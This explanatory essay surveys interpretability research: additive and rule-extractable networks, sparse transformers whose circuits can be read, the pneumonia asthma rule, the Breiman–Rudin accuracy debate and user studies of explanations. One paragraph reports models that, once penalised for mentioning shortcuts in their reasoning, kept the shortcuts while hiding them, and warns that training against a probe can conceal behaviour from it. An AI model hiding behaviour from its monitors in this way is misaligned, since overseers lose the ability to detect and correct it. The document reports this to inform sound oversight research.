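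In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, these models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing additive models. But they cannot represent *interactions*, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose again that borrowers repay if they have both a job and a mortgage, or neither. In any additive model, the scores for "both" and "neither" have the same total as the scores for "job only" and "mortgage only", so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. Developers can add a term for a pair of inputs and display it as a coloured grid, but 50 inputs make 1,225 possible pairs.

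The curves can also mislead when inputs are closely related. Suppose the bank records this year's income and last year's, which are nearly equal for most people. Training could make the curve for this year's income rise steeply and the curve for last year's fall, even though the predictions would hardly change if both rose gently. The falling curve would accurately show that the model counts a high income last year against an applicant, but it would be a poor guide to lending.

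### Networks that convert into rules

A *neural DNF model* is a small network that a program can turn into if-then rules after training. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a logical formula made of alternatives, any one of which is enough. The network has a layer of neurons that behave like "and", followed by a layer that behave like "or". Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, give each neuron the output

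tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + δ(max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|))

Inputs are −1 for false and 1 for true, and a positive output counts as true. For "and" neurons δ is 1, and for "or" neurons it is −1. Suppose an "and" neuron has a weight of 6 for each of the loan tree's conditions, "income above 37.5" and "debt at most 32.5". The term with δ is 6 − 12 = −6. If both conditions are true, the total inside tanh is 12 − 6 = 6. If only one is true, the weighted inputs cancel and the total is −6. The neuron is therefore equivalent to the rule that both conditions must hold.

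Trained weights are rarely so regular. In one example, a neuron has two major conditions with weights of size 6 and three minor ones with weights of size 2. The total is 6 if all five hold, 2 if one minor condition fails, and −2 if two fail. The neuron therefore requires both major conditions and at least two of the three minor ones. An older conversion method set every weight to 0 or to ±6, so it could only drop all the minor conditions or require all three. Baugh and colleagues split the neuron into three rules, one for each pair of minor conditions, which together match it exactly.

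They compared the rules with the original networks and with decision trees. F1 measures accuracy and penalises both false alarms and misses; a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Network F1 | Rules F1 | Tree F1 | Number of rules | Branches in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk (a logic puzzle) | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.877 | 4 | 49 |
| Breast cancer | 0.718 | 0.765 | 0.766 | 5 | 18 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 4 | 18 |
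| Diabetes | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.871 | 28 | 31,394 |

On the mushroom dataset, the older conversion method lowered F1 by 0.316, and the new one by 0.029. The rules are much shorter than the trees, but the comparison favours the rules. The tree for the diabetes dataset, with 31,394 branches, was evidently allowed to grow very large, and a smaller one might have done nearly as well.

When the inputs are named quantities, the network can learn thresholds for them, and the rules cover the whole path from input to answer. On a task about types of forest, a separate network supplied the true-or-false inputs instead, so the rules refer to conditions that nobody has named, and only the last step is readable. The new conversion method was also slightly worse than the old one on this task. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs a neuron uses, and it can't split the "or" neurons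 in the same way, because their inputs may lie between true and false.

### Language models with few connections

Logic rules do not extend easily to writing text, but developers can limit the connections between parts of a language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having so few connections per neuron makes it harder for a model to spread a concept over many neurons.

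They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. To remove a neuron or other component, they froze it at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, but freezing only the circuit severely reduced performance.

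In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. One neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
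3. That value determines which closing mark the model writes.

Unlike the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, this explanation includes how attention locates the right position, and it needs no substitute model or error nodes.

A circuit for closing brackets led to a testable prediction. The model has to write two closing brackets after a list inside another list, and one after a simple list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. In simplified terms, two open brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one open bracket among 10, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A description that predicts an unexpected error is much better supported than one that only fits past answers.

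Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the quotation circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task used nine of them. The bracket circuit's six main channels had 283 connections. The circuits for more complex tasks still contained neurons that served several functions, so nobody has yet fully interpreted even one of these models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones could be interpreted individually, which was not true of dense models.

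A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Making the weights sparser also makes a model of a given size worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way.

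They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on the use of colons had a weaker effect.

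### Choosing what a network learns

Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools during training without restricting the network's design. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* points out that every training example teaches a network many things at once. A model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate.

To see what an example would teach, Goodfire takes the gradient, which describes how training on that example would push the model's activations. It compares this with the directions of features from a sparse autoencoder:

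effect on feature i = average over tokens of aᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient at that token. In the pirate example, this gives a list of labelled features, including some for mathematics, some for pirate speech and one for sentences that begin with "So". A person, or a language model working from written principles, could then choose which changes to keep.

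Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because the network learns another way to represent pirate speech. Goodfire writes that other algorithms avoid this problem, but does not describe them in detail in the essay. It gives more specific results for its work on false statements by language models, in which a probe on a frozen copy of the model detects likely falsehoods and supplies the reward for training. Goodfire says that this reduced falsehoods and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

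This approach controls what a network learns but does not by itself make the network easier to read. It also depends on feature labels that may be wrong or incomplete. Goodfire acknowledges that features can change meaning during training, that its tools handle circuits poorly, and that its current methods can shape only relatively simple behaviour.

Training a network against an inspection tool can also make that tool less reliable. When Google accidentally penalised written reasoning, the penalty removed many mentions of shortcuts but not the shortcuts themselves. Training against an internal probe could likewise hide a behaviour from the probe without removing it. Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another, which would help only if the second set could still detect behaviour hidden from the first.

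## Whether accuracy requires an opaque model

Developers would not need to redesign neural networks or trace their circuits if a model that people can already read were as accurate. Whether such a model exists depends heavily on the task. The dispute over whether accuracy requires an opaque model is older than deep learning, and one of its best-known cases comes from a 1990s project on patients with pneumonia.

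### Eight models of the same patients

Doctors can treat mild pneumonia at home, but they have to know which cases are mild. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

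The neural network had 63 inputs, eight hidden neurons and about 600 weights. The records listed only 46 findings per patient, such as age and temperature, but the researchers entered 17 of them twice, once as a number and once as a range.

The nearest-neighbour model measured the straight-line distance between patients using the same 63 inputs, rescaled to a common range. It estimated a patient's risk as the share of the k nearest past patients who had died, with k set to 400. A small k would have made the estimates too coarse, because five neighbours allow only multiples of 20%, and most patients' risk was below 20%. But with k at 400, the explanation for each estimate consists of 400 patient records.

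A rule-learning program produced 738 rules. A second program selected from these to build six models with 90 to 427 rules each, as the researchers varied the penalty for wrongly predicting survival. When rules conflicted, each model added up the strengths of the rules on each side.

The other five methods included logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. One variant used only nine findings and ten numbers, so a doctor could apply it on paper.

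To compare the models, the researchers took the patients with the lowest predicted risk, from the safest 10% up to the safest 60%, and counted how many had died. Over this range, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Reliably detecting a difference between logistic regression and another model would have required between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the comparison. Logistic regression may have had a slight advantage, because its builders used all the records, including those of the test patients, to choose its inputs.

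One percentage point can still matter when errors are rare. Cooper and colleagues compared the network and the nearest-neighbour (k-NN) model again on many random splits of the records. Among the 30% of patients each model ranked as safest, 0.9% died in the network's group and 1.5% in the k-NN group. In a test group of 4,352 patients, that is about 12 deaths compared with 20. The k-NN model was basic, and a better measure of similarity might have narrowed the gap.

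In a follow-up study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) tested 11 models on 686 patients from another set of hospitals. A network trained to predict several related outcomes at once did best. Cooper and colleagues put more weight on small gains than the earlier study had, arguing that pneumonia is so common and costly that even a small improvement in prediction would make care significantly better and cheaper.

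### The asthma rule

The original project nevertheless decided against using a network on real patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. It compares models by *AUC*, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. On one set of pneumonia records, networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the records from the 1997 study, networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

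The problem appeared in the rule-learning program, which found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about this. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than average.

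A model used to help decide whom to admit could therefore have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept earlier asthmatic patients alive. Testing the model would not have revealed this danger, because the asthmatics among the test patients had also received that care.

The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. If hospitals also gave pregnant women unusually intensive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. Asthma had the wrong effect in that model too, but anyone could see its weight and change it.

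A researcher could easily have checked the network for the asthma pattern by running it twice on the same patient, with and without asthma, and comparing the two predicted risks. But the researcher would first have had to suspect that the network handled asthma wrongly, whereas the rule appeared in a list that people were already reading.

### An additive model that doctors can edit

Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the 1997 records. Like a neural additive model, it has one curve for each input, but small decision trees produce the curves. They also added grids for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, which brought the model to 56 terms. They used the same training and test patients as the 1997 study, and also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

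| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairs beat boosted trees, a sequence of trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. The additive model's lead over logistic regression was close to the 0.02 that the old networks had achieved, so most of the networks' gain did not require a network. Unlike logistic regression, the additive model can fit a curve for age that stays flat until 50 and climbs steeply after 66.

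The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the mistake was visible on a chart. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

In other charts, the researchers found problems that the first project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. An odd shape in the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently considered every value in that range normal and entered it as zero.

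Editing the model still depends on medical judgement. Doctors notice the problem with the asthma term only because they already know that asthma is dangerous, and they might mistake a false pattern in a less familiar finding for a discovery. They also can't tell from the records how high the corrected asthma term should be, because the records include only patients who were admitted to hospital.

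The second task also made the model harder to read. It had 3,956 inputs and nearly 196,000 training patients, and the finished model had more than 4,000 terms. That is too many charts to read, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much each one contributed to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top four terms all counted previous hospital stays. They say fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, which is still a long explanation.

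### Accuracy first or a readable model first

Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped develop decision trees and random forests, argued that accuracy should come first. In his view, conclusions drawn from a model are about the model and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it poorly, so a clear explanation of a bad model is worth little.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal trials. One of its questions singled out one district, and he afterwards overheard a judge say he had known the people there "were dragging their feet". Random forests earned an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because following the votes of 100 trees is hopeless. Breiman compared the errors of trees and forests on ten datasets, including these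 five.

| Task | Errors of a single tree | Errors of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

He concluded that people should "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". Many methods for explaining networks after training take this approach.

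Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the claim that accuracy requires an opaque model for decisions that seriously affect people. She calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She writes that when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, complex models often predict no better than much simpler ones, such as the short rule list that matched COMPAS. She also objects to comparing a modern network with CART, a 1984 program for growing decision trees, and then generalizing the result to all decision trees. Breiman's single trees came from CART. A better search might have found better trees, but it probably would not have closed a gap as wide as the one for handwritten digits.

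In her experience, readable models can even lead to higher accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair notes and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On the same data, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from correcting the data, which the researchers could do because they understood the models' results well enough to see where the results were wrong. Most tests compare models on a fixed dataset, so they don't measure this benefit.

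Simple models also leave less room for human error. If clerks enter 1% of the answers for COMPAS wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one mistake. A judge who wants to consider another factor, such as an unusually serious offence, also needs to know whether the score already includes it. According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know that.

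She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Either rule would put the burden of proof on the company.

The stronger rule would need a definition of "equally well". In the pneumonia study, error rates of 0.9% and 1.5% differ by less than one percentage point, but a regulator who treated them as equal would accept roughly eight more deaths among the 1,300 safest patients in the test group. Rudin also concedes that good interpretable models take more effort, computing time and expertise to build, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. She thinks the extra work is justified when the alternative is a flawed decision about someone's health or freedom.

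### Many equally good models

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from Rashomon sets, which are not limited to decision trees. Breiman, who named the Rashomon effect, trained a small network 100 times on simple data from different starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives the formal definition of a Rashomon set:

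R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ}

F is the family of models under consideration, L(f) is the expected error of model f on new cases, f\* is the best model in the family, and θ is the extra error people will tolerate. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

The bank can only estimate L from its six loans. The two-condition rule and the network with two hidden neurons each classify all six correctly. A vote of three neighbours, with each loan counted as its own nearest neighbour, gets five right. Its result for E depends on a tie, because A and D are equally far from E. If the bank tolerates one error in six, all three models belong to the estimated Rashomon set. Yet the rule and the neighbour vote predict that Q will repay, while the network predicts default.

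A bank choosing between these models has no reason in its records to prefer the network, so it can use the rule without any measurable loss of accuracy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) extends this to real data. If a complicated model is surrounded by many slightly different models that predict almost as well, some of them are likely to be simpler. For instance, a curve with many bends often has a smoother curve close to it. A large Rashomon set therefore makes it unlikely that accuracy requires complexity.

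She attributes large sets to noise, meaning that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. If even the best possible model were wrong about 30% of borrowers, chance alone would typically move a model's measured error in a test on 1,000 of them by √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so many models would be indistinguishable. If the best possible error were 1%, chance would move it by only 0.3 points, and the test could detect much smaller differences between models. Noise also makes complicated models fit accidents in the training data, which leads developers to choose simpler ones.

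Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman in 2001 that he had found no conflict between simplicity and accuracy. His scorecards performed equally well with anything from 27 to 36 characteristics of the borrower, and one of them slightly outperformed a network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm. She says Breiman saw a trade-off because he was thinking of linear models and CART trees, which are simpler than they need to be. The pneumonia results support her on this point, since an additive model recovered most of the accuracy lost with logistic regression.

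The same facts are less favourable to Q, because even a perfect explanation covers only the model that the bank happened to choose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes research by Brunet and colleagues (2022), who showed that models with nearly identical accuracy can give contradictory explanations. For example, the same input may count for an applicant in one model and against them in another.

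Advice can fail in the same way. The network with two hidden neurons would accept Q with a debt of 19, because Q's income would then exceed the debt by 21. The first loan network also classifies all six loans correctly, but it requires a difference of at least 25, so it would still refuse Q. If the bank retrained its model while Q was paying down the debt, Q could follow the advice and be refused again. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2020) found this problem with counterfactual explanations in general.

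### Tables, images and text

If the noise argument is right, readable models should compete best on noisy data, and Breiman's table fits this fairly well. Forests barely improved on single trees for diabetes, where even the forest was wrong a quarter of the time, but they made far fewer errors on letters and digits. The glass dataset, which had only 214 cases, fits less well, because the forest had a clear lead even though its own error rate was 22%.

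Rudin's further claim that complex networks have not "made a dent" on many noisy problems, because they can't, is too strong for tables in general. TabPFN is a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables so that it can make predictions from a new table without further training. In 2025 its developers reported that it outperformed carefully tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. That result is an average over many tables, so it does not show how much a particular bank or hospital would gain over an optimised tree or an additive model, and the gain should be smallest where the outcomes are noisiest. But anyone building a model for a table should now test a network before ruling it out.

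A network that predicts well on tables may also be doing something simple. In a study of TabICL, a similar network, researchers could match several versions with a rule based on the average of each class. If such results hold more widely, a developer could use the network to find out how accurate a model can be, then look for a simpler one that comes close. Rudin herself accepts using opaque models to set a target in this way.

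No short list of rules, however, comes close to neural networks at recognising objects or writing text. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so there is little noise to obscure the difference between a good model and a poor one. The inputs are only pixels, so the model also has to learn to detect features such as chair legs. Breiman reports that a network designed to recognise handwritten digits was wrong 5.1% of the time, against 17.1% for a single decision tree, and networks have improved enormously since then.

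Some noise-free problems also have no short solution of a given form. For example, no list of if-then rules for detecting an odd number of 1s can be much shorter than DeepRED's 128 rules, because changing any single input changes the answer.

For images, Rudin proposes keeping the network but constraining part of it, for example by making it compare parts of a new image with parts of past ones. Prototype networks do this with little loss of accuracy, but their hardest step remains opaque. They are therefore weaker evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and transparency than a rule list that matches the accuracy of a secret score.

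### Whether another kind of AI would be easier to read

Some writers on AI safety have hoped to avoid opaque networks. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (a 2014 handbook chapter), Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage algorithm never receives the applicant's race. Approvals of black applicants still fall, and a test with ten equally qualified people shows that the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, they write, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. With a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a model that links named quantities by probabilities), an auditor might discover that the algorithm penalises people who have lived in poor areas.

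This rule resembles the asthma rule, except that it uses an address instead of an illness. The tree has an advantage as long as it is short and its inputs have names, as they would in a mortgage decision.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected inspection to matter even more for AI systems that work in many domains. The chess computer Deep Blue played better than its programmers, so they could not predict its moves, but they knew it was searching for winning moves. People who build a more general system will also be unable to foresee everything it does, so they will have to verify what it is trying to achieve, which requires a design they can examine.

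By 2023, neural networks had far outperformed every other approach to language, and writers on the forum LessWrong often complained that they were "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning huge tables of numbers nobody can read. Another LessWrong writer, 1a3orn, replied in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that an equally capable alternative would probably be no easier to understand.

Part of the argument is historical. Every intelligent animal has a brain made of a great many simple connected units, and within a few years, neural networks outperformed translation and speech programs that experts had spent years writing. 1a3orn admits that this does not prove intelligence must work this way. But artificial networks are the easiest to study of the systems of this type known to be possible. Brain cells, for instance, do not fire in sync, which makes their signals harder to interpret.

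1a3orn's central claim is that models that predict text well are hard to interpret because of their subject matter. People can write about anything that exists, might exist or could not exist, so such a model has to represent an enormous amount about the world. 1a3orn therefore predicts with high confidence that any model able to predict text as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its form.

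Breiman describes a program by Yali Amit and Donald Geman that read handwritten digits using more than 1,000 decision trees and many thousands of small geometric features. Its error rate was 0.7%, close to the limit of human ability. Each tree is a set of if-then questions, but nobody could follow the trees' combined vote. The 12,802 rules that NN2Rules extracted from a small network were just as unreadable.

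But subject matter cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI's language models with few connections had much smaller circuits than ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and only the design had changed. A leading model of this kind would require far too much computation, however, so 1a3orn's claim is more convincing about practical alternatives than about all possible ones.

The argument also gives a stronger reason why a capable model must be large than why its parts must be unlabelled. Adding concept layers to a language model is an attempt to label some of these parts during training.

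1a3orn leaves open the possibility that networks will become less opaque. An astronomer in 1600 might have called planetary motion inscrutable after looking at Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, but Johannes Kepler later used those tables to discover its laws.

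## Whether explanations help the people who use them

An explanation can match a model exactly and still be useless to the person who reads it. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people a task, such as predicting a model's answer or catching its mistakes, and measuring how well they do with different explanations or with none.

### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested whether the format of a readable model matters. Inexperienced users answered questions with the help of decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules or *oblique* rules, which use weighted sums such as "income minus debt is above 20". Written as a decision table, the loan tree looks like this:

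| Income | Debt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| at most 37.5 | any | default |
| above 37.5 | at most 32.5 | repayment |
| above 37.5 | above 32.5 | default |

People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and found tables easiest to use. This may be because a reader only has to find the matching row. The advantage probably doesn't extend to large models, since each added yes-or-no condition can double the number of rows.

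### The flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and people either saw its weights or did not. The predictions were the same for nearly every flat, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

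The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each flat, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-input model's weights ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) were best at guessing its predictions, and so came closest to what Lipton called simulatability.

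This did not lead them to follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights did. Doing so would have helped, because on ordinary flats people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, which made it far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

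In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 people received a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. That disadvantage persisted among those who got no warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers had distracted people from how unusual the flat was.

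The participants were lay people using one kind of model for one task, and doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The visible weights did help the researchers, who could see that the model gave bathrooms too much weight and could work out from this what kind of flat its predictions would be wrong for.

### Similar pictures or heatmaps

For image classifiers, the choice is often between a heatmap (also called a saliency map) and a set of similar pictures. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared the two in a study of 320 lay users. Each user saw a photograph, the network's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some users also saw a heatmap, while others saw the three training images with the same label whose representations were closest to the photograph's.

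As a control, one group got heatmaps from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object in any picture. These heatmaps contained no information about the network's decision.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, 1,000 everyday categories | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
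| Heatmap unrelated to the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday categories, the real heatmaps were not significantly better than the unrelated one. Similar images helped more. When the network labelled a bird called a bee-eater as a lorikeet, pictures of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater did not have. With dogs, however, the similar images often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, which made a wrong label look plausible.

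The low scores for dogs also reflect an unusually hard test. Two-thirds of the images in the pool had wrong labels, half of them because the researchers had altered the image to fool the network. Explanations generally made people more willing to accept a label, which lowers their scores when most labels are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reweighted the results for unaltered images to match how often the network is right in practice. Users shown similar images then scored 82.9% on dogs, slightly above the 81.1% achieved by accepting every label the network gave with confidence above a fixed threshold. All the other groups did worse than that procedure.

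Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the everyday test. The six who were shown similar images averaged 76.7% and the five who were shown GradCAM averaged 68.0%, but the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

The similar images helped because people could compare the pictures for themselves. The network did not compare photographs, so the images did not show how it reached its answer. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

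### Picking the right bird

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of explanation on 950 people, 50 in each study. Besides GradCAM and ProtoPNet, they used BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of an image, and ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks at each step whether the image contains something like a particular prototype.

In one task, people saw a single prediction about a bird with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and had to pick the right one. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time in this second task.

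| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Right species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The last column covers only birds that the model classified correctly. When the model was wrong, people with GradCAM picked the right species 26.4% of the time, so the heatmaps did not help in the cases where people most needed to overrule the model.

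The ProtoTree results show that people can follow a familiar rule format, the decision tree, without being able to tell why the model took a particular branch. People answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood how trees work. But their ratings of how similar two image patches looked had almost no relation to the model's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06).

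*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by species, which is not how many of these models work. Those changes may partly explain the low results for prototypes. However, Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because pilot studies showed that the full ones, which for ProtoTree meant a tree of 511 questions, were too much for participants.

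Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said they would choose a model without them only if its accuracy were 6.2% higher for a low-risk use, and 10.9% higher for a high-risk use such as autonomous driving.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly support the earlier ones. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) pooled the results of many experiments and found that people with an AI system that gave explanations did better than people with no AI, but the explanations were not the main cause of the improvement. The type of explanation made little difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with saliency maps, similarly found that results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly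 little on the explanations.

Explanations can help a great deal on some tasks even when their average effect is small. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments to find out why their results differed. An explanation is computed from an input that the person can usually already see, so it helps mainly by drawing attention to something the person would have missed. When people tried to spot deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little to what they had already worked out from the text and the AI's prediction. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss.

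The effect also depends on the user. Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of single answers improved people's accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and unsure, the same explanations made people who enjoy effortful thinking more likely to follow its answer, and people who do not much enjoy it less likely.

There is less evidence about tabular data, such as loan applications. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on predicting people's incomes. Seeing similar cases made users more accurate when the AI was right, while seeing scores for the inputs tended to make them follow the AI too readily when it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which users see the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, also concludes that the best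 kind of support depends on the task.

Most of these experiments give people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 had any condition in which people were told the right answers as they went along. None compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't. A doctor who uses a model for years may learn when to distrust its explanations, which a ten-minute study can't measure.

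### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Explanations might also teach people something a network has learned that they have not. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another. For each position, they looked for a direction in the network's learned representations that scored positions along the preferred line higher than those along the other. Such a direction might correspond to a concept, but it has no name, and many of these directions would be useless to people.

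The researchers therefore applied two filters. They trained an earlier, weaker version of the network on example positions for each concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version find AlphaZero's moves in other examples. They also discarded concepts that were just as characteristic of games between strong human players.

Four grandmasters then worked through puzzles in three stages. They first solved some without help, then studied other examples with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody defined the concepts for them in words. All four did better at the end, although they did not learn every concept.

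This is good evidence that people can learn some of what a network has learned without tracing its circuits. It is weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts, because with only four players it is hard to tell learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine article, reports that the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding, but that it was hard to judge how complete this was. The article also points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists need to explain their methods to each other.

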